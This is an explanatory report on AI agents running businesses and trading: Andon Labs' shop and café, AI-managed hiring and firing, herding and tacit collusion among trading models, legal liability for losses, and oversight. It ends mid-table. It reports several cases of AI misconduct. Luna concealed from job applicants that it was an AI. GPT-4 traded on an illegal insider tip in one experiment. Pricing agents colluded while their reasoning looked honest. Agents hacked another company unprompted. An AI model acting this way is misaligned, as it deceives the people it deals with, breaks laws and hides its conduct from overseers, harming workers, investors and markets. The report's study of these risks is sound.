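By September the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent alone would account for $37,500 of that $40,000 drop. That leaves little for wages, stock and the model, so the $60,000 figure probably leaves out some of the shop's costs. Andon Labs never expected a profit, and store lead Felix Johnson told Axios in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that "we're not pushing sales". Because the shop exists partly to see what goes wrong, its losses are an imperfect test of whether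 an agent can run a shop.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done badly as well. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. It got an outdoor seating permit, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

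Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeat orders on the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Mona has no record of an order once it drops out of that text.

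By November, one-off set-up costs were a much weaker explanation for the café's losses than they had been in May. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing for bread, wages or rent.

### Did an AI fire someone?

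In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company called it the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a person. Its own account of the events gives Luna a smaller part:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training.
2. Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit.
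3. Luna first suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after more guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
4. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Andon Labs also acknowledged Luna "needed a nudge". Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna was too lenient here, much as Claudius was with customers who wanted discounts.

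Luna makes routine decisions alone. A post published in its name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreements with artists and changes to employees' schedules, none of which a person approved first. Andon Labs' co-founder describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That description fits routine decisions like these better than it fits the dismissal.

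### Knowing who the boss is

Luna advertised jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It didn't always say that it was an AI unless someone asked. It said that putting this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But applicants who might refuse to work for an AI need to know this, and hiding it to attract more candidates takes that choice away from them.

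The people who took the jobs did find out, and their opinions vary. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

Workers can also carry out a bad plan because each of them sees only part of it. The baristas could see the whole mistake, so they could tell that eggs were useless without a stove. But if an agent asks one person to collect a parcel, another to post it and a third to bank the payment, each errand looks harmless, and none of the three can tell that together they are selling stolen goods. A human organiser would know the whole plan. If an agent organised the work, possibly no person would, and the agent might not recognise the problem either, just as Claudius and Cash didn't when they agreed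 to the onion contract.

### Who can refuse?

Staff at Andon Market can ignore the agent, Luna. One clerk sometimes doesn't check the back room when Luna asks, because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told IEEE Spectrum in an interview quoted by Slashdot, though he also called Luna a "decent manager".

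He can ignore it because Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs him and guarantees his pay. Someone paid per task would lose money by refusing.

A worker who is free to refuse an order may still lack the authority to fix a problem. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee could not take cash or a card because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

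Andon Labs has not set a clear rule for when its own staff should step in either. Ynetnews reports that the company says people intervene only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. Yet they intervened over the late employee because Luna had forgotten a rule, which was neither illegal nor unethical. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", although people at the company reviewed the one decision that cost someone a job.

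Software has managed people for years. Ride-hailing and delivery companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use it to offer jobs, calculate pay and suspend workers, who often can't see how it reached a decision. But the company chooses what the software optimises, and the software gives a narrow range of orders, such as to collect a meal and deliver it. A language model can give almost any instruction and buy almost anything, including eggs for a café that can't cook them. Workers can argue with it in plain English, which a driver can't do with a fare calculation, but it may not retain what was agreed. Luna has also managed only three workers, whereas these companies manage enormous numbers.

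Agents may soon direct people who have much less protection than Luna's staff. RentAHuman, a service from 2026, lets agents hire people for individual tasks. Sign-ups and advertised tasks are poor measures of how much work people have completed and been paid for through such a service. In September, Andon Labs began taking applications to use Pion, the system behind its own businesses, which gives an agent access to email, a phone, a browser and a bank account. A company that uses Pion could employ its staff directly and guarantee their pay, as Andon Labs does, or let the agent hire them one task at a time.

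## Could many agents acting alike disturb markets?

Trading agents can affect people who have never used one, because their orders help set the prices of shares that pension funds and other savers also own. By contrast, an agent that orders 3,000 rubber gloves for a café costs its owner money but hardly affects anyone else.

Many agents could do harm by herding, which means making the same trades at the same time and causes prices to swing. Agents built on the same few models could read the same headline, reach the same conclusion and all sell within minutes, without communicating. Trading programs could also slip into tacit collusion, in which each one learns that it earns more by competing less, without any agreement between them. This keeps prices away from the true value at the expense of everyone who trades with the programs.

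### Why correlation matters more than numbers

Suppose 1,000 agents each trade $1,000 of the same share, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. Most of the orders cancel out. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, the typical size (standard deviation) of what remains is

$1,000 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 independent agents, ρ is zero and the remainder is about $32,000. With ρ at 0.2, it is about $448,000, or 14 times as much. If every $100,000 of net orders moves the price by 0.1%, the independent agents typically move it by 0.03% and the correlated ones by 0.45%. (In practice, price moves tend to grow more slowly than orders, which would narrow the gap.)

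Adding agents doesn't solve the problem if their trades are correlated. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 independent agents reduces the remainder from about 3% of all the money traded to 1%, but with a correlation (ρ) of 0.2 it stays at about 45%. Similarly, adding shares to a portfolio can't remove the risk they have in common.

The correlation can be high. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, which by the same arithmetic implies a correlation of nearly 0.7. But agents with similar forecasts may not place similar orders. Two agents that both expect a share to fall may act differently if only one of them owns it.

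### Do models follow the crowd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested herding directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 professionals from financial institutions in London traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

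The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns, each with a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and adjusts after every trade, so two purchases in a row raise it to about 84. If the next trader's clue points to 0, that trader should weigh it against the two purchases, value the asset at 70, and so sell. A trader who would buy regardless of the clue because others have bought is herding.

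The models followed their own clues in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where the price adjusted more slowly and copying others could be profitable, the models followed their clues 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models never herded in either version.

Part of this independence came from a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from the clue alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. One agent with a bad clue bought at 15.52 because the clue implied a value of 30, even though four traders had already sold. In the second version, herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but the models missed every one of these opportunities. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected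 payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A company that tunes its agents for profit could therefore lead them to herd.

In another test, the researchers changed the colours of the clues so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. If thousands of agents ran on a model with such a weakness, they would all make the same wrong trade.

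The experiment also gave each trader a separate clue. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same headline. Models that follow their information more closely than people do would then place more uniform orders. Hansen and Lee left this problem for other research. Their results are good evidence that these models don't readily imitate other traders, but only weakly support the idea that agents would trade differently from one another.

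### Markets full of models

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a market of language model traders to see where prices would go. Eight GPT-4o agents traded a share with an expected dividend of $1.40 per round while cash earned 5%, so the share was worth 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. When trading began at $14, the price rose to about $28 within 15 rounds. When it began at $56, the price stayed far above $28. Two of the agents were told to be optimistic and none could sell short, which may have helped to keep the price up. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models could respond to events in the same way, but did not measure how alike the agents were.

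Identical agents don't always produce bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Henning and colleagues, tested six models, filling each market with 20 copies of one model, all given the same prompt, and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. According to Hansen and Lee, the models tended to price the asset near its true value, but they had the dividends and interest rates needed to calculate it, which investors in real companies never have.

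Results from 2026 are also mixed:

- *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices in markets of model traders settled less reliably at the competitive level than prices in human markets.
- *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that model traders can produce such varied behaviour that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.
- TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 model investors, produced bubbles as optimism spread among them, Ren and colleagues report.

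*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) helps explain how both sides could be right. It replaced ordinary trading programs in a simulated market with language models of varying ability. The models often made the same mistakes at the same time, especially the more capable ones. Yet as language models made up more of the market, prices moved closer to the true value, whichever model family was used. The models' shared errors did not outweigh their correct trades. But better prices on average don't rule out worse days when the models are wrong together. The simulation also had a known true value for the traders to find, unlike a real market.

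### What could keep agents apart?

Agents may differ enough for many of their orders to cancel out. Their owners write different instructions, hold different assets and buy different data. In Alpha Arena, six models with the same prompt traded very differently, and even a single model can give different answers to the same request. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that agents in identical market conditions often made different decisions, depending on their design, information and how long they reasoned.

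Agents' shared leanings don't cancel out the way random differences do. Chatbots asked to pick winning shares tend to choose the same famous technology companies. The program around a model can also make agents act alike, as it did when the crypto agents that Barton and colleagues studied favoured currencies on a list of recent risers. Their owners' varied instructions did not remove this effect.

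Automatic selling could also disturb markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how agents built on similar models could sell together when prices fall to their stop-loss levels. Those sales could push prices down to other agents' stop-loss levels and trigger more selling. The survey describes this as plausible but does not report a case.

Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that differences among users can't remove the risk of a fault in a shared model. In their mathematical theory, the damage from such a fault doesn't become relatively smaller as the number of agents grows. Monitoring can't remove the risk either if the harmful action is irreversible, so they recommend limiting dependence on any single model beforehand.

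That conclusion assumes that no review can stop the irreversible action in time, and Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative. The assumption fits some trades better than others. A price can recover after a false alarm, and an exchange can pause trading, but neither helps an investor who has already sold at the bottom. The dependence on a few models is easy to see in the demonstration of Robinhood's in-app agents, where customers chose among three models from only two companies.

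### Programs that learn not to compete

The best-known study of collusion in securities trading, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), used much simpler software than a language model. It simulated two trading programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Each program receives an asset's true value and makes money by trading before the price reaches it.

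A small example shows why traders might hold back. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by $1. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $1,600. If each buys only 300, the price rises by $6 and each earns $1,800, but the price ends up further from the true value. Each is also tempted to cheat, since a trader who buys 450 while the other buys 300 earns $2,025.

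In markets with little random trading, the programs learned to deter this cheating. Each could see the previous price and the asset's previous value. A large price move suggested aggressive trading, and both programs then traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three quarters of the way to the level under full cooperation. When the researchers hid the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

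In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because they had learned to undervalue large trades. If a large trade lost heavily through bad luck, the program rarely tried it again and so rarely corrected its low estimate. It did correct estimates that good luck had made too high, because it kept making those trades. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

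In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. His objection matters legally because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. But whatever the behavior is called, the simulated prices were less accurate and trading was harder for others.

These programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behavior to stabilize, in a market whose rules never changed. Language models start with knowledge of how people compete and cooperate, so they may need far fewer rounds. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 agents setting product prices quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the prompt raised or lowered those prices.

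An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues came closer to a financial market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that language models acting as sellers in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message one another. Ren and colleagues report that regulatory oversight reduced the collusion and pressure from an authority figure increased it. They also describe a study in which the model with the most honest reasoning still kept prices too high, so reading agents' explanations is not a reliable way to catch collusion.

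Collusion becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports collusive increases of 22% with two patient pricing agents and 36% with three, but 11% with four and 3% with five. Mixing language models with programs that learn by trial and error prevented lasting coordination. Stock markets have far more than five traders. Customers' agents don't know a company's true value, and an order from a $1,700 account is too small to move most prices, so its owner gains nothing by holding back. Tacit collusion is a more realistic concern among a few large trading firms with better information than everyone else.

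### Warnings, and the size of the risk

Officials treat both problems as possibilities. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated, Hansen and Lee report. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that firms using advanced AI to trade could take similar positions and amplify shocks in a crisis. Seven members of the US Congress raised the issue of herding in their June 2026 letter about agent accounts, according to Finder.

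Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, who chairs the board's financial stability committee, listed correlated trading and collusion between models among the possible risks of AI in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026). She also cited Hansen and Lee's experiment as a sign that AI could lead to fewer bubbles.

Customers' agents still manage too little money to move the whole American stock market. Robinhood's agent accounts held just over $250 million in late October 2026, while more than $500 billion in shares changes hands in the United States on a typical day. If all those agents sold everything at once, their sales would equal about 0.05% of a day's trading. The value of the trades agents make is not public.

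A small company or cryptocurrency is more exposed. If agents put just 1% of that $250 million into a company whose shares normally trade $5 million a day, their buying would equal half a day's normal trading. Options and borrowed money could make the effect larger.

Agent accounts also don't include professional funds that use language models, or people who ask a chatbot and then place the order themselves. This second group may matter more. Even in 2023, before brokers offered agent accounts, trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages.

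None of these studies or official warnings traces a real market disturbance to agents built on language models. The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from simulations. Researchers have a standard measure of herding, which checks whether a group of investors ends up on the same side of a trade more often than chance would explain. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies it to agents in live markets. Brokers know which accounts belong to agents and could supply the data, but they can't tell an order that a person places on a chatbot's recommendation from any other order.

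## Who answers for the loss when a chatbot or agent is wrong?

Most losses from a model's mistakes fall on a single saver and never disturb a market. Whether the saver recovers any money depends mainly on who gave the advice and what the law required of them.

Suppose a saver in the United States has $50,000 that she needs in two years to buy a house. On a language model's recommendation, 80% of it goes into a share fund. Shares fall by 35%, everything else keeps its value, and she loses $14,000. With 20% in shares, a more defensible choice for money she needs so soon, she would have lost $3,500. The unsuitable advice therefore cost her $10,500, which is roughly what she could hope to recover.

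A language model could contribute to an investor's loss in three ways. The investor could buy a fund herself after asking a chatbot, a licensed adviser could pass on the model's recommendation, or an agent could buy the fund in her brokerage account.

### A suggestion from a general chatbot

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A chatbot's recommendation to buy a particular fund looks like advice about securities, and a monthly subscription fee looks like compensation. But the developer could argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of giving investment advice.

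It could also point to the Act's exclusion for genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to the investment newsletters of a man who had lost his registration as an adviser, because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. That reasoning fits a chatbot poorly, since a chatbot writes for one reader about her own savings.

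Trading agents raise a similar problem. In *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell ask whether the adviser would be the developer of the agent, the platform that runs it, or the firm that licenses it to customers. They think the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, may answer that question case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

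Even if a court called the developer an adviser, the saver might recover very little. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, *Transamerica v. Lewis*, a client who sues under the Act can cancel the contract and recover fees, but not investment losses. At $20 a month, two years of fees come to $480. To recover the $10,500 she lost, the saver would need another claim, such as negligence or misrepresentation under state law, and the developer's terms would limit what she could collect. OpenAI's American terms of December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. Her limit would be $240, unless a court refused to enforce it.

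Developers also restrict licensed advice in their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy doesn't guarantee that a professional has checked the answer a saver receives, and it hasn't stopped the models from giving personal recommendations. In a study by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 readily told simulated savers how much to save and invest.

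A company that puts a chatbot on its own website is easier to hold responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to one of its customers, whereas a general chatbot usually discusses funds that its developer doesn't sell.

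### A licensed adviser who used a model

The saver has a much stronger claim if a registered adviser passed on the recommendation. American advisers are fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests first, give advice with proper care, and understand her goals and circumstances, including when she needs the money. An adviser who copies a figure from a model has still given the advice. The broker Schwab tells advisers in *Navigating Risk & Regulations* that their existing fiduciary duties apply when they use AI.

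SEC chairman Paul Atkins took the same position in May 2026, saying that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Regulatory Compliance Watch, *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*).

Advisers have paid for faulty models before. AXA Rosenberg managed money with a quantitative model and concealed a coding error that weakened the model's risk controls. In 2011 the firm agreed with the SEC to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. The case concerned the concealment as well as the error, so it doesn't show that an adviser must pay for every mistake a model makes. Fiduciary duty requires care and loyalty, and a careful adviser can still recommend something that loses money. But the adviser here would have to explain why money needed in two years was mostly in shares.

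Brokers have a narrower duty. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when recommending an investment. The broker must have a reasonable basis to think the recommendation suits the customer, disclose the important facts, and deal with conflicts of interest. None of this applies to investments the customer chooses without a recommendation, so much of the argument over agent accounts is about whether the broker has recommended anything.

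### An agent in a brokerage account

Suppose the saver moves her $50,000 into an agent account at Robinhood and tells her agent to "invest this for growth", and the agent buys the share fund. Robinhood classes the account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when they use an agent. The company also states on its product page that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" connected agents. This wording matters because brokers have legal duties about what they recommend and whom they supervise.

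Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and likens an agent's suggestions to something a customer learns from the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that the customer found and connected, because Robinhood did not choose the model, write the instruction or see the reasoning behind the trade.

That argument is less convincing for the agents inside Robinhood's own app, where the company selects the models on offer, builds the tools and designs the screen the customer types on. In 2001 the National Association of Securities Dealers, whose successor FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority) now oversees American brokers, said that the more closely a message is tailored to a customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. An in-app agent that reads a customer's balances and proposes a purchase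 comes close to that description.

An early contract shows how Robinhood tried to deal with this. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is a pre-release version for employees who were testing the in-app agent, so the terms for customers may differ. It acknowledges that Robinhood operates the tools and the interface, but attributes the agent's output to the outside company that runs the model, which was Anthropic during the test. Several clauses would matter after a loss:

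- The agent "is not an investment adviser", and the user alone decides whether a strategy is suitable.
- A user who lets the agent trade without approval may not see prices or disclosures that would normally appear before a trade, and can't bring a claim over that, as far as the law allows.
- Scheduled tasks can run as often as every minute. Pausing one doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received.
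- Robinhood is not liable for indirect damages, a category in which the agreement includes investment losses, again as far as the law allows.
- Disputes go to arbitration. A complaint typed to the agent doesn't count, because the agent does not record or forward complaints.

The words "as far as the law allows" limit the disclaimer, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. If Robinhood had recommended the fund, the disclaimer could not remove its duty to act in the saver's best interest. But the terms can help Robinhood show that it never made a recommendation.

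### What other platforms promise

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the published terms of several platforms and found that all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Platform | What the customer takes on | What the platform offers or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk for trades the agent makes | Separate account, a notification for each trade, and support staff who can compare the instruction with what the agent did |
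| Public | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts, and all its actions stay within one brokerage system |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of departing from the strategy's logic | No monitoring of individual investments unless Composer agrees to it in writing |

Crypto customers get similar terms. Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement* makes them solely responsible for the risk of giving anyone else access to an account.

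These terms apply to a growing amount of trading. Robinhood has since raised its count of customers with agent accounts to about 200,000, and their trades total more than $1.6 billion, according to Finder.

The most useful item in the table may be Robinhood's comparison of instructions with trades, because agent accounts can go wrong in different ways. If the saver asked for growth and got a share fund that fell, the agent did roughly what she asked. If she asked for a bond fund and the agent bought shares, the agent made an error, but she still bears the loss under the terms. If the agent correctly ordered 10 shares and the broker's system bought 100, the broker made the error, and a disclaimer about the agent's output would be a poor defence. A record of each step would show where the fault lay.

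### Why doesn't the insurance cover it?

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers of American brokerage firms when a firm fails and customers' assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, according to Finder. This protection can give customers false comfort because it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a claim about bad advice.

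The saver has $36,000 left after losing $14,000. If her broker then failed and those remaining assets were missing, SIPC would work to restore them. It would not cover any of the $14,000 loss, whether she, an adviser or an agent had chosen the fund.

### Thirteen questions to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked the SEC to explain how the law applies to these accounts. Foster and Sherman (2026) put 13 questions to Atkins. The most important ones for a customer with a loss were:

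- Does a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties, including its duties under Regulation Best Interest?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or an adviser?
- What liability do developers have when their agents trade for ordinary investors?
- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards, such as limits on order size, records of transactions, or a process for disputes?
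- Are the SEC's existing powers sufficient, or does Congress need to act?

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had approved any of the launches, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented or manipulated information. They asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC had published none by 13 August, according to elmerdata.ai's *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The lack of a published reply is weak evidence of the SEC's opinion, because the letter came from members of the minority party, who had no power to compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately.

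Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy covers an adviser who uses a model, and probably covers an agent that a broker builds into its own app. According to the blog, it is much less clear whether the principle covers a connected agent. The broker supplies the account, a developer supplies the model, and the customer connects them, so any of the three could count as having deployed the tool.

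The SEC may clarify this through new rules. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that Atkins sees no need for a separate set of rules for AI, but that one possible rulemaking would address how the legal definitions of brokers and dealers apply to software that people trade through. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) cited the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s as a precedent for flexibility. The SEC let them operate under the rules for brokers, which are lighter than those for a full stock exchange.

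### A rule that the SEC dropped

Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to return to a July 2023 proposal that it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to find conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, and to remove the effect of any that put the firm's interests first. According to the lawyer Chris Stanley, it covered technologies that "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast" or direct investors' behaviour.

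Brian Daly, then a lawyer in private practice, objected to the proposal's broad definition of technology in an article that Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Op-Ed in Bloomberg Law* (2024) summarises. He later became director of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, so he now has a large say in what replaces the proposal.

The proposal targeted faults such as an app encouraging frequent trading because the broker earns money from each trade. It would not have helped the saver if the model had simply misjudged how much risk she could take. It covered brokers and advisers but not the developers of general chatbots.

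Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Daly acknowledged several basic issues were still open, including whether an AI tool could count as investment advice and who is responsible when its information is wrong. According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), he said that worries about liability were slowing AI adoption but "should not be insurmountable". In October the division's director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Advisers can act on that because they already know what they owe their clients, but it doesn't settle what a broker owes a customer who has connected her own agent.

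### Where Britain draws the line

International Adviser reports in *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* that the UK's FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Whether a tool is regulated therefore depends more on its purpose than on how sensible or personal its answers sound. If two savers received the same answer from the same model, one through a general chatbot and the other through an authorised firm's advice service, only the second would have a regulated firm to complain about.

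That firm's customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the firm to pay compensation. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, unlike SIPC, can pay for losses from the firm's unsuitable advice, up to a limit. Users of a general chatbot have neither option, so the third of young investors in the FCA's survey who expected compensation were mistaken.

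A British broker that let customers connect agents would fall somewhere between the two. It would not have to check whether trades that customers direct themselves are suitable. But since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the Ombudsman decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable. A customer could argue that the broker should have foreseen that agents might place absurdly large orders and capped them. She would not first have to prove that the broker gave her a recommendation, which the American best-interest rule would require.

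### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. "Put 80% in shares" is probably too general to qualify, but "buy this fund" could qualify if the reply is based on the saver's circumstances. A firm that gives such advice must check that it is suitable, and under the detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, repeated this point for AI in May 2024. In March 2025 it warned ordinary investors about relying on public AI tools to choose investments.

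The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not cover a saver whose shares fell after she followed a chatbot's advice. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble excludes purely economic loss. The saver would have to rely on the contract or on national law. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but it abandoned the plan in 2025.

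### When nobody meant to break the law

A trading agent can also harm strangers, and the customer may then have to answer to a regulator. Suppose an agent told to "make as much as you can" places an order to buy 5,000 shares in a small company. Other traders see the demand, and the price rises. The agent sells 500 of the customer's shares at the higher price, then cancels the large order.

If the agent never meant to buy, this is spoofing, which American futures and commodities law defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it goes through. Many American fraud and manipulation cases also require scienter, a guilty state of mind. In human traders, investigators look for it in messages and repeated patterns of orders. LexBlog's lawyers doubt that anyone has the required state of mind when an autonomous agent chooses its orders. The agent's written reasoning may not settle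 the question, because models' explanations often don't match what drove their decisions.

In an older dispute over simpler software, a 2017 fault at the Singapore crypto exchange Quoine left a program owned by the trading firm B2C2 without market prices. The program used a fallback price and sold ether at about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. To decide what B2C2 had known, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the code, because the program could only do what he had set it to do. This approach works poorly for a language model, whose developers didn't write down in advance which orders it would place.

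Inside information raises the same difficulty. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 received an illegal tip and usually traded on it. Under American insider trading rules, it matters whether the trader was aware of the information. If a customer's agent found such a tip while she slept, only the agent would have the information.

Regulators do not always have to prove intent. One American rule on commodities fraud also covers reckless conduct, so it could apply to a customer who ignores repeated warnings about her agent's orders. EU and UK regulators can penalise manipulation that sends false signals to the market even if they cannot show it was deliberate. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instructions, Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace scienter if no person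 is behind a financial crime.

Robinhood's test agreement makes the user responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". That clause can settle whether the user or Robinhood bears the cost, but a prosecutor still has to prove intent.

### Should customers bear the risk of tools they choose?

Supporters of the current arrangement argue that the customer picks the agent, writes the instruction and keeps the profits. People who trade for themselves have always been free to make bad trades. A broker that had to judge whether every agent's order suited the customer would need to know why the customer wanted it, and might ban agents instead. Some customers would then move to crypto wallets, where they have even less protection.

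Full compensation would also encourage reckless bets. A customer who stakes $1,000 on an even chance of doubling it or losing it all breaks even on average. If the broker refunds her losses, she gains $500 on average, and more if she stakes more.

Foster and Sherman start from what customers expect when they trade through a registered broker. They worry that calling an agent a third-party tool could let a broker avoid duties it would otherwise owe. Customers also can't easily judge these tools, while brokers can prevent some losses cheaply. A cap on transfers would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens, and a broker could add similar caps for all its customers at once.

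The objection about reckless bets applies to refunds for bad investments, not to compensation for errors. A broker could have a duty to provide sensible order limits, accurate records and a way to stop an agent, without having to guarantee that the agent's trades make money. The case for also requiring suitable recommendations is strong for agents inside a broker's own app, because the broker chooses the models and profits from the service. It is weaker for an agent that a customer connects herself.

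Even a clear rule about errors would leave disputes over what the customer meant. If the agent in the ROAR example bought again ten minutes after its first purchase and the shares fell, the customer would call the second trade an error, and the broker could reply that the agent had followed her instruction exactly.

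## Can human oversight of a model's decisions work?

If the agent in the ROAR example had requested approval before its second purchase, the customer could have refused and avoided the dispute with the broker. Human oversight is a person's power to understand, approve, change or stop a model's decisions. It can take several forms, and each misses different mistakes.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
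|---|---|---|
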